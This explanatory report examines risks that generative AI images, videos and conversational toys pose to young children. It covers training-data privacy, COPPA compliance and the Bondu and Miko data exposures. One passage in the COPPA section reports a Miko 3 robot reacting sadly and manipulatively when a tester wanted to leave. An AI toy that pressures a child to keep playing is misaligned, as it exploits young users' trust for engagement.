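A second filter, usually a classifier, can check the finished picture. The classifier scores how likely the picture is to be unsafe, and the service can withhold anything above a chosen score. *LLM-Storyteller* has no such filter and does not screen what the child says. Its developers acknowledge that a robot for real children would need both checks.

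Even a good classifier would miss some of what matters to a small child. *AI-Assisted Social Story Intervention for Special Education* (2026) reports an expert review of 21 illustrated stories for autistic children. The reviewers rated the pictures highly, but one noticed background characters who seemed to be laughing at the child hero. A filter for blood or nudity would not flag a group of smiling people, but in a story meant to explain a social situation, a child could learn from the picture that other people will mock him.

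NC State University's *How Parents and Kids Really Feel About AI-Generated Images in Children's Books* (2025) describes a study ("They all look mad with each other...") in which 13 families with children aged 4 to 8 read stories with AI-made and human-made pictures. The children were more sensitive than their parents to the feelings in the pictures, and more likely to notice when these didn't match the text.

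The parents worried more about mistakes that could encourage unsafe behaviour. If a generator draws a smiling child sitting on a hot stove, for example, a four-year-old may not recognise the error as an adult would, and may think it is safe to sit there. Most parents would accept AI pictures if a person had written the story and an expert had checked the images. The researchers also tried small labels under each picture, but most families neither noticed nor used them. Parents preferred a notice on the cover, where they would see it before buying the book.

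An image generator can also mislead a child by producing a picture when it cannot fulfil the request. *Children's Mental Models of Generative Visual and Text Based AI Models* (2024) lists what children aged 7 to 12 asked DALL-E to draw, including an eight-year-old's request to "show my mom". DALL-E had no information about the mother's appearance, so it could only invent a woman. An eight-year-old might find this funny, but a younger child might wonder why the computer thinks a stranger is their mother.

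### How few studies include preschoolers

Most research on children and image generators involves schoolchildren. University of Washington researchers (2024) worked with 12 Seattle-area children, the youngest aged seven, who used ChatGPT and DALL-E. *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?* (2026) tested a storytelling system with 40 pupils aged 7 to 12 at a public elementary school. *The role of generative AI in facilitating children's creative thinking* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 original studies and found possible benefits for creativity, but it focused on ages 6 to 15 and excluded studies that covered only under-fives.

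*Applications of generative AI in early childhood education* (Zhang, Halili and Zainuddin, 2026) reviews 29 studies published between December 2022 and July 2025, covering stories, conversation and teaching materials as well as pictures. Children took part in 20 of these studies, but only three of the 20 were limited to children under six, and those three included about 44 children in total. In one of the three, which ran for four weeks in nine South Korean families, children learned more words from AI stories matched to their interests than from generic ones.

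The review found that the benefits consistently depended on an adult's active involvement. The systems often produced material that was too difficult for the children, or so inconsistent or unsuitable that adults had to screen it. This makes a story generator more useful to a parent who prepares a story in advance than to one who wants to hand the child the phone.

Some designers start by consulting adults. *StoryEcho* (2026) describes a system that generates stories for picky eaters. Its developers planned it after interviewing six parents of preschoolers and six kindergarten teachers. Such interviews can show what families would find practical, but not how a five-year-old will react to a picture.

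### AI-made videos for toddlers

Toddlers can also see AI-generated images that no one in the family asked for. Jenny Radesky, a developmental behavioural paediatrician at the University of Michigan, described "AI slop" to Brookings (2026) as AI-generated visual content, usually short videos, that is engaging but often meaningless. Her laboratory asks parents of toddlers for links to the YouTube videos their children have watched, then rates the videos for quality. She said that AI slop aimed at children began to appear a year or two before the interview.

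The New York Times examined more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children. The Star's *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* (2026), a reprint of the investigation, describes a horse with two arms and four legs hatching from an egg in a version of "Old MacDonald". The reporters watched videos from popular children's channels, then scrolled through YouTube Shorts, its short-video feed, for 15 minutes at a time. In one session that followed a CoComelon video, more than 40% of the clips appeared to contain AI-made visuals.

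Fairplay, which organised a letter to YouTube, later gave that figure as the share of recommended videos that followed popular preschool shows, but the newspaper had reported it for a single session. It shows that a toddler's feed can fill up with AI videos, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

AI-generated videos for children are cheap to make. 张 (2026), in *AI垃圾视频泛滥影响儿童对真实世界认知*, summarises Spanish and Canadian reporting on them for Chinese readers. One YouTube account offering road-safety videos for children opened in April 2025 and uploaded more than 4,000 videos in about 13 months, roughly ten a day. In one road-safety cartoon, two children cross a street and one suddenly turns into a balloon and floats away.

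Rachel Franz of Fairplay argues that this matters because preschoolers are still learning how balls roll and how animals are born. Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan who makes AI videos for children full-time, told the Times that children's television has relied on visual effects for years. She has a point, since small children have long watched animals talk and drive cars. But a good cartoon usually breaks the rules of nature to serve the story, whereas the balloon child interrupts the lesson about crossing the road. Researchers have not established whether such videos change what children believe about the world, so it is easier to defend the objection that they teach very little.

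After reporters sent it examples, YouTube stopped five channels from earning advertising revenue and blocked them from YouTube Kids, its app for children. It also removed three hyperrealistic videos from that app. But blocking a channel from YouTube Kids does not help a child who uses ordinary YouTube on a parent's account. Allison Sims, one of the mothers the Times interviewed, used her account to occupy her two-year-old while she made dinner, and the girl soon worked out how to scroll through Shorts. Sims eventually removed the YouTube app from the iPad.

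YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI content but does not require labels on animated AI videos for children. The Times found that creators did not consistently disclose realistic AI content. The American Academy of Pediatrics advises parents to avoid AI-generated content for young children, which is hard if they can't tell which videos are AI-generated.

In April 2026 more than 200 organisations and experts signed Fairplay's letter, according to Fortune (2026). The Star's *Advocacy groups urge YouTube to protect kids from 'AI slop' videos* (2026) reports that they asked YouTube to label all AI-generated content, keep it off YouTube Kids, stop recommending AI videos to anyone under 18, and give parents a switch to turn them off. YouTube replied that it has "high standards" for YouTube Kids and limits AI videos there, VietNamNet reported.

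YouTube has also taken broader action. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that YouTube had terminated 16 channels with 4.7 billion views and was testing viewer surveys to identify slop. Surveys are a poor way to protect toddlers, who can't answer them and often watch while their parents are busy. In August, *YouTube explains its AI slop policy* (McClure, 2026) reported that the site still allowed AI-generated videos under a set of rules but would not pay some of their creators. Withholding money should reduce the supply, but a switch for parents would let families act without waiting for YouTube to judge each channel.

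### A family photograph in a storybook

Sarwar (2026), in *AI slop stories are spoiling the childhood*, complains that older relatives are giving young children personalised books written by AI. Personalising the text takes only the child's name, but illustrating a hero who looks like the child usually requires a photograph.

*AutiHero* (2025) is a research system that makes illustrated stories for autistic children. A parent uploads photographs of the child and other people in the story. The system's server uses an OpenAI image model to turn each photograph into a stylised portrait, removing identifying details of the face but keeping the person's general appearance. A model then illustrates each page from a description of the scene and the images of the characters.

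This design limits how widely the child's photo is shared, because later steps can use the portrait instead. But the original photo still goes to both the server and the image model, so the family depends on two organisations to handle it properly. The portrait is not fully anonymous either. If the child can recognise himself in it, a neighbour may too, especially if the story uses his name.

A parent can also make a storybook with a general chatbot such as Gemini. If Google treats an uploaded photograph like the rest of a chat, the default settings for adults let it keep the picture for months and train its models on it. Parents should therefore upload pictures only in a temporary chat, which avoids both, and save the finished story themselves.

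Parents normally consent for a child who is too young to understand the choice. A grandparent ordering a birthday present made from the child's picture usually can't, and a parent who uploads a photograph of a birthday party can't consent for the other children in it. The US children's privacy rule covers some biometric data, but it applies to information collected online from children, so it is unclear how it applies when an adult supplies the picture.

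Australia has drafted a code that may cover more of these cases. It would apply to services that children are likely to use and, according to OAIC, the country's privacy regulator, to some services primarily concerned with children's activities. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the regulator intends to include family photo-sharing apps. Mallesons (2026) reports that by default a service could collect only "strictly necessary" information about a child. A secondary use would need time-limited consent, from a parent if the child is under 15, and children would gain a right to ask for their information to be destroyed. The parent uploaded the photograph to make the storybook, so training a model on the photograph would probably count as a secondary use. The regulator must register the final code by 10 December 2026, but the code may take effect later.

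### Children's photographs in training data

A child's picture can also help train an image generator even if no one in the family has used one. The best-documented case is LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with their captions. LAION, a German nonprofit, built it from the archives of Common Crawl, an organisation that copies much of the public web. The list contains no pictures, so anyone who wants to train a model on it has to download the images from the links.

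In June 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported finding 170 photographs of Brazilian children through LAION-5B. One showed a two-year-old girl touching the fingers of her newborn sister, and the caption and embedded information revealed both girls' names and the hospital where the baby was born. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported another 190 photographs, this time of Australian children. One showed two boys, aged 3 and 4, holding paintbrushes, and its caption gave their full names and ages and the name of their preschool in Perth.

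Many of these pictures had been fairly private. Families had posted some on personal blogs, and schools or hired photographers had uploaded others. Human Rights Watch could not find them through an ordinary online search. One image came from a YouTube video that its creator had set to "unlisted". Some were online a decade before LAION-5B existed, so the parents could not have foreseen this use.

Human Rights Watch examined less than 0.0001% of the dataset and said its count of 190 photographs of Australian children was probably far too low. That is surely right, but the count can't be scaled up to the whole dataset, because the researchers were presumably searching where they expected to find such photographs. If they had sampled at random, 190 in a millionth of the dataset would imply about 190 million in total, many times the number of children in Australia.

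LAION confirmed that the photographs were in the dataset and promised to remove them. It had already withdrawn LAION-5B in December 2023, after researchers at Stanford found links to suspected child sexual abuse material. On 30 August 2024 it released a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion entries. LAION (2024) says it removed 2,236 links that matched child-protection organisations' lists of suspected abuse material, and that many of these were probably dead. It says it also removed any links that matched 399 from Human Rights Watch, and that only some of those 399 led to private information.

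Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) confirmed the removals and counted 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children. These numbers may differ from LAION's because LAION counted links, and one photograph can show several children.

LAION and Human Rights Watch disagreed about what removal achieves. LAION urged families to take the pictures off the public web, because deleting a link from its dataset does not delete the photograph. Human Rights Watch replied, in effect, that families should not have to do this, and that removing links does not change models already trained on the old dataset. Both are right about the limits of the other's remedy. Taking down a photograph prevents new downloads but does not remove the copies people already have.

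Human Rights Watch says that models can produce identical copies of training material, but LAION disputes that models trained on its dataset do this with personal data. Exact copying is probably less likely for a family snapshot that appears once in the dataset than for a famous picture that appears thousands of times. But a model that has learned from many photographs of children can create a convincing likeness of a child who was never in the dataset. Removing a child's picture therefore does much more to keep the child's name and preschool private than to prevent fakes.

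The most serious misuse of image generators is making sexually explicit fakes of children. Human Rights Watch reports that girls in both countries have been victims of this, though the cases it describes involved girls with social media profiles, not preschoolers. Australian criminal law treats such images of children as child abuse material.

Removing a picture from one dataset does not remove it from others. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examines CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion images and captions that researchers released in April 2023. CommonPool also takes its links from Common Crawl, using copies of the web from 2014 to 2022, so it may well include some of the pictures that LAION removed. Outsiders can inspect both collections, but Human Rights Watch points out that it could not have done its research on AI companies' private datasets.

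Human Rights Watch asked Australia to use its children's privacy code to prohibit the scraping of children's personal data into AI systems. The draft code mainly sets duties for online services that children use or that deal with their activities. It could make the operator of a preschool's photo-sharing app handle the picture of the two boys more carefully, but it is harder to see how it would apply to an organisation in another country that copies the picture from a public page.

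## The US children's privacy rule applied to a talking toy

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the main US law on children's privacy, applies when a small child talks to a toy that sends the child's words to a company. It does not apply when an adult uploads a child's photograph to an ordinary website. Congress passed the Act in 1998 to give parents control over the data that companies collect online from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, wrote the rule that implements the Act and enforces it. The FTC amended the rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

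Suppose a company sells a plush owl for ages three and up. The owl sends a child's speech to the company's server, which turns it into text and passes the text to an outside provider's language model. The company keeps the transcripts so that parents can read them in an app and the owl can refer to earlier conversations. A four-year-old tells the owl that Daddy is in hospital.

### Whether the rule covers the owl

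COPPA applies to commercial websites and online services. *A Guide for Business and Parents and Small Entity Compliance Guide*, written by FTC staff, counts connected toys as online services. A foreign company must also comply if it aims its toy at children in the United States.

The rule applies only if a service is directed to children or the company running it knows it is collecting data from a child. eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, the government's online copy of the rule, lists what the FTC considers when deciding whether a service is directed to children, including the subject matter, any animated characters and where the company advertises. Since 2025 the list has also included marketing plans, customer reviews and the ages of people who use similar products.

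The rule covers the owl because its box is marked "Ages three and up." Stating no age, as FoloToy did with Kumma, probably wouldn't exempt a maker, because a talking teddy bear looks like a children's product on most of these measures. Banning under-13s in the terms of service wouldn't be enough either. Some services that appeal to children but mainly serve other people may ask users their age and protect only those who say they are under 13. The owl's maker can't do this, because young children are its main customers.

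The rule covers a general chatbot on a parent's phone only if the provider has "actual knowledge" that a particular user is under 13, and the provider has no duty to investigate. Anyone who read Josh's son's two-hour conversation with ChatGPT about Thomas the Tank Engine would probably guess that a small child was talking. But the staff guide, discussing online forums, says a company may lack actual knowledge if nobody at the company is aware of what the child posted. If the same reasoning applies to chatbots, a child on a borrowed phone may get less legal protection than a child with a toy owl, even if they say the same things.

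The rule also doesn't apply if the company never receives the data. The staff guide says an app is not collecting personal information if it works with a photo stored on a child's device without transmitting it. The Open Toys kit would probably fall outside the rule too, because its model runs on a computer in the family's home.

### Who is responsible

The rule puts its duties on the "operator", which here is the owl's maker. The maker is still the operator if it hires another company to run the server or transcribe the speech, because data that a contractor collects for the maker counts as the maker's own. The staff guide describes companies behind child-directed services as strictly liable for data collected through them, so the maker is liable even if it didn't know what a supplier's software was doing.

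The model provider is harder to classify. The rule distinguishes third parties from companies that support a service's "internal operations" and use the data for nothing else. Internal operations include maintaining the service and personalising its content. Generating the owl's replies isn't clearly on the list, but it could count as maintaining the service because the toy can't work without them. The classification affects how the maker may obtain consent and what it has to tell parents.

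The provider may also have its own duties if it knows that it is collecting data directly from users of a child-directed service. The staff guide says an advertising network will probably have this knowledge if the service tells it that the content is for children. By the same logic, a model provider takes on a legal risk if it asks whether a developer's product is for minors, as Anthropic did when PIRG applied for access. A provider that doesn't ask may avoid this risk, so the rule creates a poor incentive.

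The owl's provider could still argue that it collects nothing directly from the child, because it receives the text from the maker's server. That argument would be weaker for a toy that streamed the child's voice straight to the provider.

### What counts as personal information

A recording of a child's voice is personal information even if the child says nothing revealing. A serial number or internet address is also personal information if it can be used to recognise a user over time and across different services. A transcript may not count on its own, but information about a child or the child's parents does count if the company collects it from the child online and combines it with an identifier. The owl's maker stores transcripts under the family's account, so the rule covers the remark about the hospital.

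The 2025 amendments added biometric identifiers, including voiceprints, which are sets of measurements that software can use to recognise a speaker. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), which explains the amendments, points out that biometric data could identify a child for life, because people can't change their bodies as easily as an email address.

Several industry groups wanted the rule to cover biometric data only if a company used it to recognise someone. The FTC refused, partly because companies might then collect the data and keep it for later use. The owl's maker, for example, would still need consent to create voiceprints that help the toy ignore the television.

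The FTC had also proposed covering all "data derived from voice data", but dropped this after critics said it was too broad and could interfere with products such as connected toys. If software guesses from a child's voice that she is sad, the guess is therefore not necessarily a biometric identifier. It might still count as information about the child if the maker stores it with her account. The FTC has said that the law doesn't cover inferences based on sources other than the child, but that doesn't settle whether it covers inferences from the child's own speech.

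As with an uploaded photograph, the rule generally doesn't apply to a name and birthday that a parent types into the owl's app, although the FTC expects companies to keep confidential anything parents supply while giving consent. The rule does apply if the child tells the owl the same birthday. It also seems not to cover a clone of a parent's voice, which Witpaw's app offers to make, if the parent supplies the recording.

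### Telling parents and getting permission

Before the owl collects anything, its maker must notify a parent and obtain verifiable parental consent. The method used to obtain consent must be reasonably designed to ensure that the person giving it is the child's parent. The notice must state what the company will collect, how it will use the data, and which third parties or types of third party will receive it and why. A fuller notice must be available from the app's home screen, and it must name all third parties and include the company's retention policy.

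The FTC first proposed letting companies list either the names or the categories of third parties in the online notice, but decided that parents should get both, along with the purposes of the disclosures. Stating the purposes might have shown parents which company in Curio's policy supplied the toy's model. However, a maker might avoid naming its model provider by treating it as internal support instead of a third party.

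Parents may also see the notice too late. The staff guide recommends showing it at the point of purchase but says the rule doesn't require this, so a parent might learn where the owl sends a child's speech only after the child has unwrapped the toy.

The rule lists several acceptable ways to obtain consent:

| Method | What the parent does | Can the maker use it if it discloses data to third parties? |
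|---|---|---|
| Signed form | Returns it by post, fax or scan | Yes |
| Payment card or online payment | Completes a transaction that notifies the account holder | Yes |
| Call | Speaks to trained staff by phone or video | Yes |
| Identity document | Has it checked against a database or matched to a photo of their face | Yes |
| Security questions | Answers questions too hard for a child of 12 or under in the home | Yes |
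| Email or text message | Replies, after which the maker confirms by another message, a letter or a call | No |

In 2025 the FTC added text messages to the ways parents can give consent. It also stopped requiring companies to charge the card when parents consent by payment card. An organisation that certifies companies' compliance had told the agency that, when companies offer the card method, up to 11% of parents use it if they know the charge will be refunded. The FTC expects more parents to use it now that no charge is required.

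The model provider's status affects how the owl's maker can obtain consent, as the last row of the table shows. If the provider only supports internal operations, sending it data is not a "disclosure", so the maker could obtain consent by text. If the provider is a third party, sending it the child's words is a disclosure, even though the owl can't work without doing so, and the maker must use one of the stronger methods. A cautious maker would use a card or an identity check.

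These methods are better at showing that someone is an adult than that the adult is the child's parent. The staff guide says a company that properly uses a payment card or government identification doesn't have to check further. A grandmother who gives the owl as a present could probably complete the setup herself, though the law is meant to leave that decision to a parent.

A friend who comes to play is a harder case. The owl records his voice too, but his parents may never have heard of the toy, and the rule doesn't list visitors as an exception to parental consent.

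A parent with an excited child waiting is much more likely to agree without reading the notice than a four-year-old is to forge the parent's consent. The rule offers some protection against this, because a company may not make a child disclose more than is reasonably necessary to take part in an activity. For example, a toy owl that tells stories has no obvious need for the family's street address. The FTC says a parent's consent cannot override this limit.

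### When the model provider may use the data

Since the amendments, a company has needed separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is "integral" to the service. The FTC explains that a disclosure is integral if it is necessary to provide what the customer asked for. The owl can't answer without a model, so sending the remark about the hospital to the model's provider for a reply should count as integral, and the parent's general consent covers it.

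The FTC says that disclosing children's data to third parties "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" is not integral to the service. So if the provider also wants to keep the child's words to train a future model, the parent must agree to that specifically. If the parent refuses, the maker can't stop the child from using the owl for that reason. The same applies to disclosures for advertising or in return for payment.

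The maker may ask for both permissions while the parent sets up the owl, provided the parent takes a separate action for each, such as ticking an empty box. The FTC will not accept a design that misleads or pressures parents. Some companies warned, plausibly, that extra requests would cause "consent fatigue", but a single general request would make it much easier for parents to miss that they were agreeing to AI training.

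The separate consent rule covers only disclosure to third parties. If the owl's maker trains its own model on the transcripts, the parent's general consent may be enough if the notice mentions the training. The FTC has said that companies may collect children's data to improve their services if they state this purpose, explain why they need to keep the data and give a timeframe for deleting it. A parent who would refuse to let OpenAI train on a child's conversations could therefore agree, without noticing, to let the toy company do so.

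### The exception for voice requests

A company doesn't always need parental consent to collect a child's voice. In 2017 the FTC said it would not act against companies that briefly held a recording only to replace typed words, such as a search request. The staff guide gives the example of a toy that listens to a child's question, searches the internet and speaks the answer. In 2025 the agency added a similar exception to the rule.

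To use it, the company must meet all of these conditions:

- It collects a recording of the child's voice and no other personal information.
- It uses the recording only to respond to the child's specific request.
- It does not disclose the recording.
- It deletes the recording immediately after responding.

The company must still explain this in its online notice, but doesn't have to contact the parent directly.

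The owl's maker can't use this exception for the toy as described. Even if it deletes each recording immediately, it keeps a transcript containing information about the child, linked to the family's account. The transcript counts as other personal information, and keeping it for future conversations goes beyond answering a request. Much of what small children tell toys also isn't a request. A child who says "Daddy's in hospital" may need comfort, but the exception was designed for searches and commands.

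A simpler owl might qualify if it answered questions about animals, deleted both the recording and the text after each answer, and never asked for the child's name. The 2017 policy explicitly excluded toys that requested personal information by voice. It is less clear what happens if the child volunteers a full name, but children often talk about themselves, so the maker would be safest getting consent anyway.

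The exception gives makers a reason to store less, though parents then have no transcript to read.

### Keeping, protecting and deleting conversations

Under the amended rule, companies may keep children's personal information only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purposes for which they collected it, and never indefinitely. They must also publish a written policy that states those purposes, the business need for keeping the data and a timeframe for deleting it.

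Curio says it deletes transcripts after 90 days, which is the kind of limit the rule calls for, but the rule sets no maximum period. The FTC says a company with a business need may keep data for a specific time after a child last used the service. If the owl's maker promised to delete everything a year after the last conversation, and a child used the toy from age three to seven, the company could still have the remark about the hospital when the child was eight. It would have to justify keeping the old transcripts for so long, and letting the owl refer to past conversations is a weak reason for keeping every word.

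Parents can ask to see what the company has collected from their child, have it deleted without waiting for the deadline, and refuse any further collection. The company must check that the person asking is a parent, without making the process too burdensome. Deletion means removing the data so that nobody can retrieve it in the normal course of business. If the owl stores memories or summaries separately, as Witpaw's app does, clearing only the chat history would not satisfy a request to delete everything. It is less clear what the maker would have to do about a model it had already trained on the transcripts, since the model may not contain a sentence that anyone can look up.

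A parent who exercises these rights may lose the talking function the family paid for and be left with an ordinary plush owl. The rule lets a company end the service if a parent orders deletion or refuses further collection, although the company still can't demand more data than an activity needs.

Companies must also have a written security programme that suits their size and the sensitivity of the data. The owl's maker must put at least one employee in charge, assess the risks every year, and test and update its safeguards. Before it sends data to the model provider, it must take reasonable steps to determine that the provider can protect the data, and it must get written assurance that the provider will do so.

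The FTC says a contract isn't essential and that an email or the provider's standard terms can serve as the assurance. This spares small companies some legal costs, but they may end up relying on terms nobody negotiated. A written security programme doesn't guarantee good security, for example if a small company hasn't tested its website, but it gives investigators something to check after a failure such as the exposure of children's conversations at Bondu.

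### How the FTC has enforced the rule

Courts can fine companies up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC staff guide. If a court counted each child as one violation, the maker of an owl used by 1,000 children could in theory be fined about $53 million. Actual penalties depend on factors such as how badly the company behaved, its size and the type of data involved. States can also enforce COPPA, and New York has brought several cases.

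The FTC acted against connected toys before generative AI arrived. In January 2018 it announced a $650,000 settlement with VTech, whose Kid Connect app let children send messages and recordings to contacts their parents had approved, according to JD Supra. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over allegations that it had kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failed to honour parents' requests to delete data. That case concerned the older Alexa, but a generative toy that keeps years of transcripts would raise the same issue.

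The closest recent case involved Apitor, a Chinese company that sells programmable robots for ages 6 to 14. Reed Smith's *It's All About the Kids* reports that users had to download an app and give it permission to access their location. The US government alleged that a third party in China had collected children's location data through the app without parental consent. The Record's *FTC fines toy manufacturer for allowing Chinese third-party to collect kids' data* reports that Apitor had claimed in its privacy policy to comply with COPPA. The settlement, announced in September 2025, included a $500,000 penalty, which was suspended because Apitor could not pay.

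The Apitor case is a useful warning to the owl's maker, although Apitor's robot was not a conversational AI toy. A company can choose its language model carefully and still break the law through third-party code in its phone app. The problem probably extends to newer products. *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users* (Amir, June 2026) reported warnings that apps for AI toys were collecting personal data and might have more permissions than they should.

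Larger companies have paid more. Disney agreed to pay $10 million in 2025 after the FTC alleged that it had failed to mark some children's videos on YouTube as "made for kids". The missing labels allegedly enabled targeted advertising and data collection without parents' consent, according to Nicholls and Metrey (2025) in *Hudson Cook Enforcement Alert*. In August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a $400 million settlement with TikTok and its owner, ByteDance. TikTok was to pay $300 million immediately and the rest after a court entered an order.

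MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reported in September that a federal judge had refused to approve that settlement, which would have cancelled an earlier consent decree between TikTok and the FTC. The headline figure is therefore an uncertain guide to what TikTok will finally pay, and an even poorer guide to what a small toy company would face.

In September 2025 the FTC also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, which are built to sustain a human-like relationship. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, limit use by young people and handle personal information. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) notes that the FTC used a power to conduct broad studies of an industry. An order under this power does not accuse a company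 of breaking the law.

None of the seven was a toy company, but several supply models to outside developers, so their answers could show the FTC what a provider knows about the children who use toys built on its model. Teenagers' use of companion chatbots was a major reason for the inquiry, and its findings may not apply to three-year-olds, who usually have an adult nearby to set up the device.

Womble Bond Dickinson's *Overview of FTC’s 2026 Children’s Privacy Focus* reports that FTC staff were preparing to enforce the amended rule. Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs Focus on Kids Privacy Sparing Rulemaking* quotes an FTC official, Mufarrige, who said children's privacy would "play a big role in our enforcement docket" but that the agency would make new rules more sparingly than under the previous administration. AI toy makers should therefore expect the FTC to apply the existing rule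 to them rather than wait for one written about toys.

### What the rule doesn't cover

COPPA governs what happens to a child's data but does not regulate what a toy tells the child. The staff guide says the rule was not designed to shield children from particular types of content. FoloToy's bear, Kumma, could have had the same explicit conversations without violating COPPA if the company had properly notified parents, obtained their consent and protected the recordings.

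The rule also does little about toys that try to keep a child playing. The FTC proposed tighter limits on using certain data without consent to encourage children to use a service. It withdrew the proposal after critics said the wording would also restrict helpful prompts, such as homework reminders. One nonprofit asked the FTC to address chatbots' engagement techniques, but the agency decided not to add rules on such techniques at that time.

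The agency can still use its general power against unfair or deceptive business practices. It has said it may do so when companies encourage prolonged use that increases the risk of harm to children. To bring such a case over Miko 3's sad reaction to a tester who wanted to leave, it would need evidence, beyond the manipulative remark itself, that the practice had misled customers or was likely to cause substantial harm. Studies of young children with AI toys have not yet measured such harm.

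## The Bondu exposure and the storage of children's conversations

In January 2026 a mother who had pre-ordered two AI toys for her children asked her neighbour Joseph Thacker, a security researcher, whether they were safe. The toys came from Bondu, a San Francisco company whose plush toy remembers what a child tells it and keeps transcripts for parents to read. Thacker asked a friend, Joel Margolis, to help, as he describes in *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* (Thacker, 2026). After about half an hour of searching, Margolis found what looked like a login page for parents, with a "Login with Google" button. When he signed in with his own Google account, he got into the console that Bondu used to run its toys, and Thacker was able to do the same with his.

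The console checked that each man had a Google account, but not that he worked for Bondu. The researchers also found that anyone who guessed a child's ID number could retrieve that child's profile, because the server didn't check whether they were entitled to see it. An intruder could have exploited either error without stealing a password or breaking any encryption.

### What outsiders could read

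Margolis found the console on 10 January, and WIRED reported the exposure on 29 January, the day Thacker published his own account. Hassan (2026), a US senator who wrote to Bondu the following week, put the number of transcripts at more than 50,000. According to Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026), every conversation was exposed except those that parents or staff had manually deleted.

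None of these accounts gives the number of children. Bondu's *AI Child Safety* mentions more than 2,200 families in a test programme that lasted over 18 months. If most of the transcripts came from those families, each family had about 23 on average, enough to learn a good deal about a small child.

The console also showed the child's name and birth date, the names of relatives, the child's likes and dislikes, the name the child had given the toy, and goals the parents had set. It showed the toy's approximate location and whether the toy was awake. The researchers could have restarted toys and updated their software, but Thacker says nobody could listen through the microphone or change what a toy said during a live conversation.

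Hassan warned that thieves could use a child's identity to take out loans, which the victim might not discover until adulthood. She also quoted one researcher's fear that someone could use the information to lure a child into danger. Thacker did not list home addresses or Social Security numbers among the data he could see, and without them both crimes would be harder for a stranger. An estranged relative who already knows the address may be a greater danger. Such a person could learn from the transcripts that a parent is in hospital and gain a four-year-old's trust by knowing what she calls her toy.

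### Bondu's response

Margolis emailed Bondu's support team at 4:43 on a Saturday afternoon and contacted the chief executive through LinkedIn an hour later. He sent a full report at 6:44, and the console was offline by 6:54. Bondu fixed both errors by the next day, and found and fixed a few others like them. Thacker praised the company for taking the report seriously.

Malwarebytes reports that Bondu's chief executive said the company saw "no evidence" of access by anyone else, and had hired a security firm and added monitoring. Thacker says the console's logs showed only his and Margolis's visits. This is reassuring, but it depends on Bondu's own check. Thacker doesn't say whether the company also looked for earlier visitors who might have retrieved profiles by guessing ID numbers.

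Hassan asked Bondu what its conclusion was based on, how many children the exposure affected and whether the company had warned its customers. She gave it until 23 February to answer.

She also questioned Bondu's claim that only "authorized core team members" who need personal data can see it. Thacker reports that everyone at the company shared the customer support work, so everyone had access. Even if the login had worked properly, an intruder could have gained access by tricking one employee. Bondu's *FAQ* still made the same claim in October 2026.

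### Miko's recorded replies

On 11 February 2026 two more US senators wrote to Miko about a different exposure. Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026) said their staff had examined a Miko 3 robot's network traffic and found what appeared to be all of the toy's spoken replies, which anyone could download. The files went back to December 2025 and came from thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of conversations. The Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data* adds that the replies often included names and details of the conversations, and that Miko took the files down after receiving the letter.

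Miko's chief executive, Sneh Vaswani, denied any "breach or leak of user data", according to 700WLW's *AI Toy Maker Reportedly Exposed Thousands Of Responses To Children* (2026). He said that Miko doesn't store children's voice recordings and that no personal information was publicly accessible. The senators' staff found no children's voices, so he may be right about the recordings. But a reply that uses a child's name contains personal information, and NBC News could follow conversations from the toy's replies alone.

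Miko's *Privacy policy* (2026), updated seven weeks later, gives deletion rules for the child's voice and the text of both sides of a conversation. It doesn't clearly cover audio files of the robot's replies, the kind of data the senators' staff had found.

### Earlier leaks from connected toys

Toy companies leaked children's data before their toys could hold a conversation. In 2015 an intruder broke into the systems of VTech, the maker of the Kid Connect app, and obtained information on millions of children, including photographs and chat messages. In 2017 it emerged that the maker of CloudPets, stuffed animals that let children and their families exchange voice messages, had left a database open to the internet, exposing about two million recordings. Both leaks involved messages that someone had decided to send. A generative toy, however, asks questions and encourages the child to keep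 answering, so its maker can end up with a record of what the child says during ordinary play.

### Why makers keep what a child says

Bondu tells parents that it stores data so that the toy can "learn and grow" with the child. Thacker saw that the company's server gave the language model the child's profile and earlier conversations as context. The model itself has no memory of the child, so the toy can ask on Friday about Monday's visit to the dentist only if someone has stored that fact. This is a reason to keep some facts for as long as the child uses the toy, but not to keep every word. A short summary would usually be enough, although an intruder could read it more quickly than full conversations.

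Parents who want to know what the toy said need a full transcript, because a summary might leave out the one bad reply. They also need the transcript to stay available until they have time to read it. But a leak of these transcripts would reveal family arguments, illnesses and anything else a child mentioned, in the child's own words.

Safety checks give makers another reason to keep full conversations. Bondu's software scans for signs of danger and alerts the parent, who can read the chat history to see what happened. The company says it errs on the side of caution, so some alerts will be false and parents will need the context to recognise them. If a maker also stored the alerts, an intruder could use them to find the conversations likely to be the most sensitive.

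Hassan asked whether Bondu monitors conversations for signs of abuse, and whether it checks that a chat isn't evidence of a crime before a parent deletes it. Parents normally have good reason to want a child's words deleted, and US privacy law gives them the right to have this done. But if the child has told the toy that a parent hits him, deleting the chat could destroy the only record. Checking every deletion would protect some children, but the company would have to read many families' private conversations.

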